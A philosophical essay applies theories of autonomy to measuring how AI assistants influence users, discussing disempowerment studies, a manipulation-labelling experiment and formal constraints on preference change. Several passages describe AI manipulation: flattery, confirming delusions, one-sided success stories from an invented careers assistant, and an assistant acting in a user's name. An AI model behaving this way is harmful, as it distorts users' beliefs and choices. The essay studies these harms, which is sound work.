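If people can lose their autonomy by wanting the wrong things, they can also lose their protection against paternalism, and those whose choices their neighbours dislike are most at risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports that many feminist philosophers like content-neutrality for similar reasons. On a content-neutral view, a woman who devotes herself to her family can be as autonomous as one who lives alone and answers to nobody. Uma Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who veil in public and live in relative seclusion at home. They know that this limits their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and social standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating them as dupes. She would count a choice as autonomous if a normal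 adult with no serious impairments made it without outright coercion.

### The deferential wife

Thomas Hill's example of the deferential wife raises the question of whether a person can endorse something and still not be autonomous. She wears the clothes her husband likes, entertains his guests, and leaves her friends behind when he gets a better job in another city. He doesn't defer to her about anything in return. She seldom forms interests or ideals of her own, and she ranks any she does form below his.

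Westlund points out that this woman passes Frankfurt's test easily, because she has no mixed feelings about her role. Paul Benson argued that Christman's 1991 conditions also miss cases like hers. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look, so she spends a lot of time and money on her hair and make-up. Benson thinks she has absorbed the link between beauty and worth so deeply that she wouldn't have resisted it even if she had noticed it forming. Christman's 2009 conditions could also miss her case if she judged the fashion industry's influence by standards she got from the fashion industry. But if she learned how much money companies make from her dissatisfaction, she might get angry, and then Christman's account would agree with Benson that she isn't autonomous.

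Better information might not change the wife's mind either. Susan Babbitt imagines the wife reasoning well, knowing everything relevant and vividly picturing each life she could lead. Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose deference, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. If so, an ideal advisor could recommend that she keep deferring.

Jon Elster's idea of an adaptive preference helps explain how people come to want so little. In his example, a fox finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he never wanted them. He adapts without noticing, to escape the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to poor working women in India, such as Vasanti, who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad but simply part of a woman's lot.

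Elster objects to how the preference formed, so a historical theorist can agree with him and remain content-neutral. The fox might well disown his new indifference if he saw where it came from. But people also adapt to live with misfortune. A man who goes blind and comes to love radio plays has adjusted to what is available, and few would say that his love of them isn't his own. The important difference between him and Vasanti seems to be that she adjusted to an injustice, which a content-neutral theory doesn't take into account.

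Marilyn Friedman tries to keep content-neutrality while still treating some endorsed choices as less autonomous than others. She considers a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious view of marriage. Friedman counts the decision as autonomous if that view expresses what the woman really cares about, but warns that choices made under coercion are less likely to reflect a person's deeper concerns. She also considers the woman less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. This seems humane, but it ranks people partly by what they choose, which content-neutrality forbids.

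### What the critics would add

Philosophers who think the deferential wife isn't autonomous disagree about what she lacks. Hill thinks she makes a moral mistake by failing to respect herself as her husband's equal. Natalie Stoljar used the term "feminist intuition" for the reaction that preferences shaped by oppressive norms of femininity can't be autonomous. In a 2000 essay, she argued that only a theory that limits what a person can autonomously prefer can justify this intuition.

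Benson proposes a weaker requirement about the person's attitude to herself. His example is a passionate, excitable woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him and the science he appeals to, so she believes him and loses confidence in her own judgment. Her reasoning is intact, and she had what looked like good reasons for her new opinion of herself. Benson thinks she has still lost autonomy, because she no longer sees herself as competent to answer for what she does. He insists that his requirement doesn't commit anyone to liberal ideas of equality. In *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (Benson, 2011), he says it leaves plenty of room for other views of self-worth and for relationships that fall short of an ideal.

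Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's situation, not her state of mind. On her account, an autonomous person has actual power and authority over the matters that shape her life. The deferential wife lacks this power because she is subservient, whether or not she wants to be. Oshana's best-known example is a woman under the Taliban who can't earn a living, has no custody of her children, and needs a male relative's permission to travel. Endorsing this life doesn't give her control over it. Oshana doesn't restrict what an autonomous person may want, however. A competent man who has just left jail and longs to go back is autonomous because he now runs his own life.

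Westlund takes a middle position. She requires an autonomous person to be disposed to answer for her commitments when others challenge them, but does not restrict what those commitments are. She imagines two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate role. One will listen to critics and respond, even if they never convince her, and the other won't. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. She expects the deferential wife to fail this requirement, because when the wife gives reasons, they are her husband's.

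### Christman's reply

Christman objects that Oshana's account makes autonomy depend on a controversial political ideal. He thinks it implies that people can govern themselves only under egalitarian arrangements, although reasonable people disagree about equality.

Christman has more sympathy for Westlund, but he suggests treating her condition, that a person be ready to answer to others, as part of competence instead. Commenting on her work in the same symposium as Benson, he asks why this readiness should be required. If the purpose is to make sure that a person has thought her values through, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. If the purpose is to have people relate to each other in a certain way, Westlund has brought in an ideal of social life and her theory isn't neutral. A woman may face every objection and return to exactly the values she started with, which suggests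 that they were hers all along.

Westlund argues that an autonomous person holds herself to a demand, and that a demand is something one party makes of another. If machines can only ask questions and can't hold anyone to account, this would explain why answering to a machine isn't enough. Benson and Christman both challenge her on neutrality. Benson thinks anyone who holds herself answerable already applies a standard to herself, and that people disagree about such standards.

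Others think Westlund's theory counts too many people as autonomous. James Rocha, also in the symposium, says it would include a woman who has absorbed the Taliban's view of women so thoroughly that she can defend it against any challenge. Stoljar argues in *Answerability* that being ready to answer challenges may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy.

Christman's strongest point is probably the one about overruling people. Rocha replies that people owe respect to anyone with the capability for autonomy, whether or not she exercises it. A critic could then say that the deferential wife isn't governing herself and still have no right to interfere. This reply works, but it weakens the word "autonomous". If the capability is what protects her decisions, saying that she isn't autonomous has no direct consequences for how others may treat her. It becomes a criticism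 of her circumstances, which may be what Oshana wanted.

### A user who lets an AI system decide

Suppose Nadia lets an AI assistant make her personal decisions, such as which job to take, whether to go on a second date and how to answer her sister's complaints. She knows how its developers trained it and that it tends to flatter. She has spent a year deciding for herself and a year following the assistant, and she prefers following it.

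Frankfurt would accept this arrangement, since Nadia wants the assistant's advice to be what moves her. Dworkin would too, as long as she can still question it. Christman would also accept it if her reflection is sound, since she knows how the arrangement came about and doesn't feel estranged from it. An evaluator who agrees with them may test her knowledge and her ability to reflect. If he finds no problem with either, he has no reason to record a loss of autonomy, even if he feels uneasy. He could still think the arrangement is bad for her, but he would have to show that a better-informed Nadia would advise against it.

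Hill's objection does not clearly apply to Nadia. The deferential wife ranks her interests below her husband's, whereas Nadia follows advice to pursue her own interests, as a patient does with a good doctor. She would become more like the wife if, after some years, she had no wishes left for the assistant to serve. An evaluator who follows Hill would therefore look for preferences Nadia formed without the assistant, and could count her contentment as part of the problem if she had none.

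On Benson's account, Nadia's reasons for delegating matter most. "I'm busy, and it's good at this" expresses no doubt about her own standing, but "I can't be trusted to decide" does. If she gives the second reason, an evaluator could mark the assistant down for encouraging that belief, even if she is grateful to the assistant.

To apply Westlund's condition, an evaluator would have to challenge Nadia's decisions and see how she responds before reaching a verdict. If she defends the job she took, or explains why she trusts the assistant about jobs, she passes. If she opens the assistant to ask what she should say, she is in much the same position as the wife. *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (2022) recommends Westlund's approach when a person's own experience of her autonomy conflicts with an outsider's judgment.

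For Oshana, autonomy depends on who is actually in control. If Nadia can overrule any recommendation without penalty, she arguably still directs her life. If the assistant holds her passwords, accepts jobs in her name and has become the only one she talks to, she doesn't, even if she approves. The evaluator doesn't need to ask Nadia how she feels to check the assistant's permissions, her alternatives and how hard it would be for her to stop using it.

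An evaluator who gives the assistant a low score hasn't yet overruled Nadia, because the score alone doesn't change what she can do. But if the developer responds by training the assistant to refuse such requests, she loses something she knowingly chose, and so does everyone like her. Christman's worry about paternalism then applies to the developer.

### Scoring deference in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues faced this dispute when they studied a week of conversations with Claude from December 2025. Their definition of disempowerment is mostly content-neutral, apart from its requirement of accurate beliefs. They compare a person's judgments and actions with her own values, which they think each person has to discover for herself. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about what lives there,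 pressure her into caring less about the forest, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Each would disempower her whether or not saving the forest is right. They also say that deference isn't disempowering in itself, because adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority.

To score the potential for disempowerment, the researchers first had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screen out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. The rating for beliefs is severe if the assistant confirms delusions or makes things up. For value judgments and actions, the rating depends largely on how much the user delegates. It is severe if she systematically hands over moral judgments or outsources many decisions in different areas of life.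 By these descriptions, Nadia would probably get a severe rating for actions, however well she understood what she was doing.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that severe potential was rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions (about 250 of the 1.5 million conversations). Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

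The researchers checked the larger model's ratings against human labels, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. This agreement shows only that the model applies the scale roughly as people do, not that delegating a decision is bad for the person who delegates it.

To defend scoring the potential for disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant to a doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what she understands about her illness, so the potential exists even if he never abuses his position. This is close to Oshana's view, because it depends on who holds power and not on how the patient feels. But Sharma and colleagues add that the potential becomes actual harm only if the doctor departs from what the patient considers to be in her interest, and Christman could agree with that.

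To find actual harm to value judgments and actions, the researchers relied more on the user's own verdict, such as regret. In the main sample, they found no case in which an assistant had distorted someone's value judgments. A content-neutral theorist can take that as weak evidence that most of these users were getting what they wanted. The researchers warn against reading much into it, since people may regret something without telling the chatbot, or lose themselves for years without noticing. A search that relies on users' own verdicts would also miss someone like the deferential wife, who would never have complained.

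Sharma and colleagues suggest that the above-average share of thumbs up for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential may point to a weakness in training on short-term approval, but it could also reflect a robust desire to defer. If people have that desire, Dworkin would see nothing wrong with it in itself. Hill would expect high ratings from anyone who had stopped taking her own judgment seriously. The thumbs can't settle the matter because they record how users liked the delegation, which the scale rates separately, and the philosophers disagree about which measure should count.

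Anthropic's summary for general readers goes further than the paper. It defines severe potential as influence so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the user's autonomous judgment, and it also says that users give up their agency voluntarily and Claude obliges. Oshana would see no conflict between these descriptions, but Christman would ask why someone loses her autonomy by knowingly handing over a decision.

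In a smaller experiment in the paper, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 create 3,600 artificial conversations in which a user, for example, asks what to do or wants a claim confirmed. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply and used a model to grade new replies to them. A direct answer to a moral question counted as disempowering, while refusing, asking for consent or pointing the user back to her own values did not. The grader sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply added something like "but you know best". Benson might think the phrase matters if it reminds the user that she is answerable for the decision. For Oshana, the phrase would make no difference unless the user then acted differently.

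Sharma and colleagues recommend that future studies interview users. An interview could establish that Nadia understands the arrangement and has no regrets, and Christman would need little more to consider her autonomous. Oshana would also want to know what happened the last time Nadia disagreed with the assistant.

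## What each account tells an evaluator of AI influence to measure

An interviewer has time to ask only some questions of Nadia, the user who lets an AI assistant make her personal decisions, and which ones he should ask depends on which of the three main accounts of autonomy he uses.

| Account | Who judges | Under what conditions | What she judges | Question to put to users | Main way the measure errs |
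|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The user as she is now | A calm moment, with no new information | Whether this desire should move her to act | "Do you want this to be what moves you?" | It passes an influence that changed her higher-order attitudes along with the desire |
| Historical | The user as she is now, looking back | After a truthful description of how the change came about, with nothing distorting her reflection | Whether the desire, given its history, has a place in her life | "Now that you know how you came to want this, would you rather be rid of it?" | Her answer depends on a description that may be slanted or leave things out |
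| Full-information | A better-informed version of her (in practice, the user after a briefing) | After someone corrects her false beliefs and tells her about the alternatives | What is good for her in her actual circumstances | "Knowing this, what do you want yourself to want?" | The briefing may create the wish that it should only reveal |

The hierarchical question is the easiest to ask, because the evaluator doesn't have to find anything out first. A thumbs-up button is easier still, but it records what people think of the assistant rather than what they think of the change. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, personalisation changed what participants did, but the researchers detected no matching change in how participants rated the AI or how strongly they endorsed its recommendation.

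Answering the historical question requires a description of the influence, and software can write part of that description during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels manipulative replies, highlights the manipulative wording and names the hidden aim it may serve. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a language model that the researchers had told to pursue a harmful hidden objective. People who saw the labels shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who didn't. The earlier warnings about biased writing suggestions hadn't reduced belief shifts, perhaps because they didn't identify particular messages, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

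A smaller shift shows that people resisted, but not whether those who shifted anyway would want their old beliefs back. The researchers knew the hidden aim because they had written it, but an evaluator of a commercial assistant may not know what its training rewarded. Length is also a problem. Twelve people who tried an early version rarely used its side panel, which listed every tactic and aim so far, and described the amount of information as overwhelming. They found a one-page summary easier to follow.

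Kanwal and Tran mention a finding from their own earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting those beliefs changes what they want. This is relevant to the full-information question because an evaluator who asked such students only whether they approved of their plans would have recorded preferences that changed once their beliefs were corrected.

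Whatever the user's own verdict, Mele would examine whether the influence bypassed her control, and Oshana who actually holds power over her life. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses measurements closer to Mele's approach. The researchers compare people who talked with an AI to people who had none, measuring changes of belief and commitments such as signing a petition or giving money. They also have a language model count manipulative cues in the conversations, and they consulted psychologists, economists and other experts about which cues most threaten people's ability to deliberate. Mele would also want to know whether participants could drop their new beliefs afterwards.

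### One assistant, three scores

In this invented example, an AI careers assistant has led 1,000 people with steady jobs to want to work for themselves. Training rewarded it for high ratings, and it told these users many success stories but mentioned few failures.

An evaluator first asks each user whether she wants to be guided by her wish to work for herself. He then explains how the assistant worked and asks whether she would rather be rid of the wish. Finally, he gives her balanced information about earnings, insurance and failure rates, and asks whether she still wants to work for herself.

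| Users | Approve now | Don't disown the wish after learning how it arose | Still want it after balanced information | What a typical user is like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likes the idea, doesn't mind how she came to it, and accepts the risks |
| 170 | Yes | Yes | No | Shrugs off the one-sided stories, but hadn't known what insurance would cost |
| 60 | Yes | No | Yes | Feels that the assistant played her, but has the savings and clients to succeed |
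| 20 | No | Yes | Yes | Distrusts her new appetite for risk until she sees that her own risk is small |
| 190 | Yes | No | No | Likes the idea only while she knows neither how she got it nor what it would cost |
| 30 | No | Yes | No | Thinks the wish is foolish, but regards it as her own foolishness |
| 40 | No | No | Yes | Resents the wish and the assistant, though self-employment would suit her |
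| 110 | No | No | No | Wants her old contentment with her job back |
| 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 500 | |

The assistant scores 80% on the hierarchical question, 60% on the historical question and 50% on the full-information question. An evaluator who counts only users with a yes on all three would report 38%, and one who counts users with a yes on any of them would report 89%. All of these figures are correct, so a company that published one without stating the question behind it would tell its customers very little.

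The largest group the accounts disagree about is the 190 users who merely approve now. A hierarchical theorist has no objection to how the assistant treated them, but the other two kinds of theorist think it has failed them. These are also the users who would press thumbs up. Of the 200 users who disapprove now, 60 would want to work for themselves once they had the facts, so training the assistant to avoid present disapproval might deprive them of a change that would be good for them.

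The choice of question can also decide which version of an assistant a company releases. Suppose a revised version mentions failures as often as successes, and scores 70%, 65% and 60% on the same three questions. The original scores higher if the company asks only whether people approve, but the revised version scores higher on either of the other questions.

Finding the overlaps requires asking the same people all three questions, and the earlier questions may affect the later answers. A user who has just learned that the assistant misled her may distrust the evaluator's figures on insurance. The 100 users who disown the wish and then want it after all may have changed their minds between questions. By the last question, they have read the evidence and decided for themselves, which gives their wish a new history, and Christman could accept that wish as theirs.

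An evaluator could avoid this by putting each question to a different random group, but would then learn the three percentages and not how the answers overlap. If 80%, 60% and 50% say yes, the share of users who would say yes to all three could be anything from zero to 50%. It could be zero because every 1,000 users would give 200, 400 and 500 "no" answers, and that total of 1,100 is enough for each user to have given at least one. Asking every user all the questions in a random order is probably the best compromise, since the evaluator can then check whether the order matters.

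The scores don't measure whether the 400 users who disown the wish can get rid of it. If it fades within a week, they have a complaint about the assistant but not a lasting loss of control. On Mele's account, an evaluator would ask them again after a month.

### Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. It applies an endorsement test to users' reliance on Claude: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, relying on Claude for a piece of code can be acceptable if the person doesn't want to learn to write it herself.

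According to the constitution, the situation is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

The rule doesn't specify what reflection involves. The coding example and the person who wants to improve her abilities fit the hierarchical account, because both depend on the user's own attitude to being someone who gets this kind of help. But if reflecting only means consulting her present attitudes, a user could endorse reliance that is bad for her, as Nadia may. The constitution's two standards, her endorsement and her interest, would then conflict. This conflict is much less likely if reflection includes learning what the reliance will do to her,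 as it would on a full-information account.

The constitution also tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, so it doesn't simply let Claude overrule Nadia for her own good. Askell and colleagues say they generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, so the vagueness may be partly deliberate. Vague guidance is reasonable for a conversation, but an evaluator scoring thousands of conversations has to pick a meaning.

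For influence on beliefs, Anthropic uses a test closer to the historical account. Claude's constitution says that influencing people in a way Claude expects them to be "upset about if they learned about it" is a red flag for manipulation. Christman would ask for more than upset. A user might be annoyed to learn that flattery had made her more receptive and still be content with the opinion she reached, as the pianist is content with his playing. The constitution's test is about the influence, which she can rightly object to even if she keeps the opinion.

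The definition of manipulation itself does not depend on the user's judgment. It covers illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency", which is close to Mele's idea, and it raises the same difficulty about how to classify flattery and one-sided selection.

Claude has to guess how the user would react. To turn the rule on reliance into a measurement, an evaluator would have to ask a sample of users. On the hierarchical reading, the evaluator would ask them at a calm moment whether they want to go on relying on Claude for the task. On the full-information reading, the evaluator would first tell them what is known about the effects on their skills and friendships. For the historical test, the evaluator would have to tell them how Claude had influenced them, and then ask separately about the influence and the resulting opinion. Anthropic could also have Claude record its guess before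 each interview. If Claude regularly predicted more endorsement than users gave, Anthropic would know that Claude was judging its own influence too favourably.

### Endorsement as a limit on what a system may do

Kanwal and Tran turn endorsement into a mathematical constraint. In their model, an AI system tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and constraints limit how it may do so. As in Carroll and colleagues' model, θₜ stands for the person's preferences at step *t*, but Kanwal and Tran represent her beliefs separately, as bₜ. A trajectory, τ (tau), records everything that happens up to the final step *T*, including her changing preferences and beliefs, the system's actions and the way it presented things to her. The constraint on reflective endorsement uses the quantity

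J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

D_refl measures how dissatisfied a person is with the trajectory when she judges it by her final preferences, θ_T. It is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The designers choose a tolerance, ε_refl, and the system may act only in ways that keep her dissatisfaction within it.

A system could still satisfy the constraint by changing her, as Alice's assistant did. But she judges the whole trajectory, including how she came to have her preferences, and in that respect the constraint resembles Christman's account. Christman would insist that she have an adequate description of the trajectory, whereas the formula specifies the preferences she judges by but not her beliefs. It therefore leaves open whether she judges what happened or what she thinks happened. Alice probably thinks the assistant reassured her because there was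 little to worry about, and given that belief she has nothing to object to.

To fit Christman's account, D_refl would have to measure Alice's reaction to an accurate description of the trajectory and allow for reflection under various conditions. Kanwal and Tran note that one could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment, and say they chose a fixed endpoint for simplicity. The choice matters a lot in Alice's case because she may judge her diet differently after a contented year than after a heart attack.

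Their other constraints resemble other accounts. Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values. The system adds up a measure of disagreement between these layers over time,

J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ)

where sₜ is her situation at step *t*, including her beliefs, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant conflicts count for less. The total must stay within a tolerance.

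This resembles the hierarchical account, and Kanwal and Tran cite Frankfurt on the layer of longer-term commitments. But Frankfurt thought that someone who has sided against a craving and is fighting it is not divided in the way that matters most. The formula would penalize her struggle, and a system could reduce the penalty by persuading her to stop resisting. To fit Frankfurt's account, the measure would have to record which desire she wants to act on.

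Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may change a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline:

Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here π is the system's way of acting, π₀ is the baseline, E is the expected value and *d* is a measure of distance. The change at each step must stay under one limit, and the sum of the changes under another. This approach comes closest to the historical theories because it depends on how a preference came about, but it measures only the amount of influence, not the kind. An excellent argument and a hypnotist's suggestion count equally if they change someone's mind by the same amount. Mele would count only the influences that bypass the person's control toward the limits.

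Comparing expected values can also miss influence. If preferences are numbers on a scale, the comparison would show no influence from an assistant that was equally likely to push a person strongly in either direction. The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education, where leaving a student alone would be a poor one.

Epistemic integrity resembles the full-information account in a weaker form. The system must not, on average, increase the factual error in any belief that affects the person's preferences:

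E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ)

where ℰ measures the error. Kanwal and Tran apply this only to factual mistakes and exclude moral disagreements. It would rule out frightening Alice with an invented statistic, and also calming her with selected truths if they left her with a wrong idea of the risk. But someone who starts out badly misinformed and stays that way satisfies it, whereas Railton's advisor would know better. Matching his account would require the system to correct the mistake, or an evaluator to correct it before asking her what she wants.

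The last constraint, empowerment, requires the system to keep a person's options open, including her ability to form new beliefs and preferences, when it is unsure what she wants. This is closest to Dworkin's later view of autonomy as a capacity, and a little like Oshana's concern with actual control. But the constraint applies only when the system is uncertain, whereas both philosophers would want Alice to keep these abilities even if the system knew her tastes perfectly.

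Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They leave open how to measure disagreement, dissatisfaction and distance, what tolerances to set and what baseline to use, and they say these choices involve moral commitments as well as empirical assumptions. An evaluator would have to make those choices before using the constraints to test an assistant.

### A language model that guides the reflection

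People often have no settled opinion when an evaluator asks for one. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model help people work out what they thought. They did this to train AI systems on individual people's values instead of an average. They weren't testing influence on users, but their method is a detailed attempt to find out what people endorse on reflection.

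In their first study, 21 participants at the University of Waterloo judged when a blue character in a simple computer game was behaving "respectfully". The character moves around a grid of orchards that belong to different characters, picking apples and collecting garbage. The researchers explained the rules thoroughly beforehand so that disagreements would reflect opinions and not misunderstandings.

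The system showed each participant a few varied examples, and she explained her verdict on each. The language model, GPT-3.5, then suggested which features of the character's behaviour she was relying on and others she might consider. She replied, and could revise her explanations once if her view had changed. Seven participants did so. The system then asked about an example for which its prediction was least certain. Finally, the model used the entire conversation to predict her verdicts on new examples.

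Blair and colleagues compared the reflective system with one that received examples and explanations but held no reflective conversation. Participants had labelled 50 examples after their dialogues, and the researchers used 20 of these to test both systems. The reflective system had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for the other system. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score about 50%.

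In the second study, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. The reflective system predicted 65% of their decisions and the comparison system 53%. With so few people, the size of the gain is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4 to 27 percentage points).

In the second study, an ordinary neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels scored 79%, better than the reflective system, which used only six examples. In the first study, the individual networks scored only 59%. The dialogue therefore seems most useful when people disagree widely and the evaluator can't ask each of them for many judgments.

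The dialogue also changed people's views. In interviews afterwards, participants said their ideas of respect had grown more nuanced, and several had reconsidered them because of features the model proposed. Blair and colleagues take this as evidence of the value of reflection. Some of it probably is, since a person may realise that she had overlooked something she cares about. But participants labelled the test examples only after the dialogue, so the study can't show how they would have labelled them without it. It is easier for a model to propose a criterion and predict that a person will apply it than to discover the person's own criterion. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model's influence on participants.

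Because the dialogue added no facts about the game, it tested the effect of thinking harder, which is the "reasoning well" half of the full-information account. To support the claim that participants would hold these views with better reasoning, the researchers would also need to collect labels before the dialogue and assign participants to models with different instructions. If a participant's idea of respect depends on which model she got, it isn't what she would think under good conditions in general.

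The historical account would be unusually easy to apply here, because the transcript records where each criterion came from. The researchers could point out to a participant that she hadn't mentioned garbage until the model brought it up, and ask whether she wants to keep that criterion. For the hierarchical account, they would ask whether she wants her final idea of respect to guide her own judgments. She could give consistent labels and still think of them as an exercise for a study.

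An evaluator could try such a dialogue with Nadia, using a system other than her own assistant. He would have to give her the transcript afterwards, mark every consideration the system introduced, and ask which ones she accepts.
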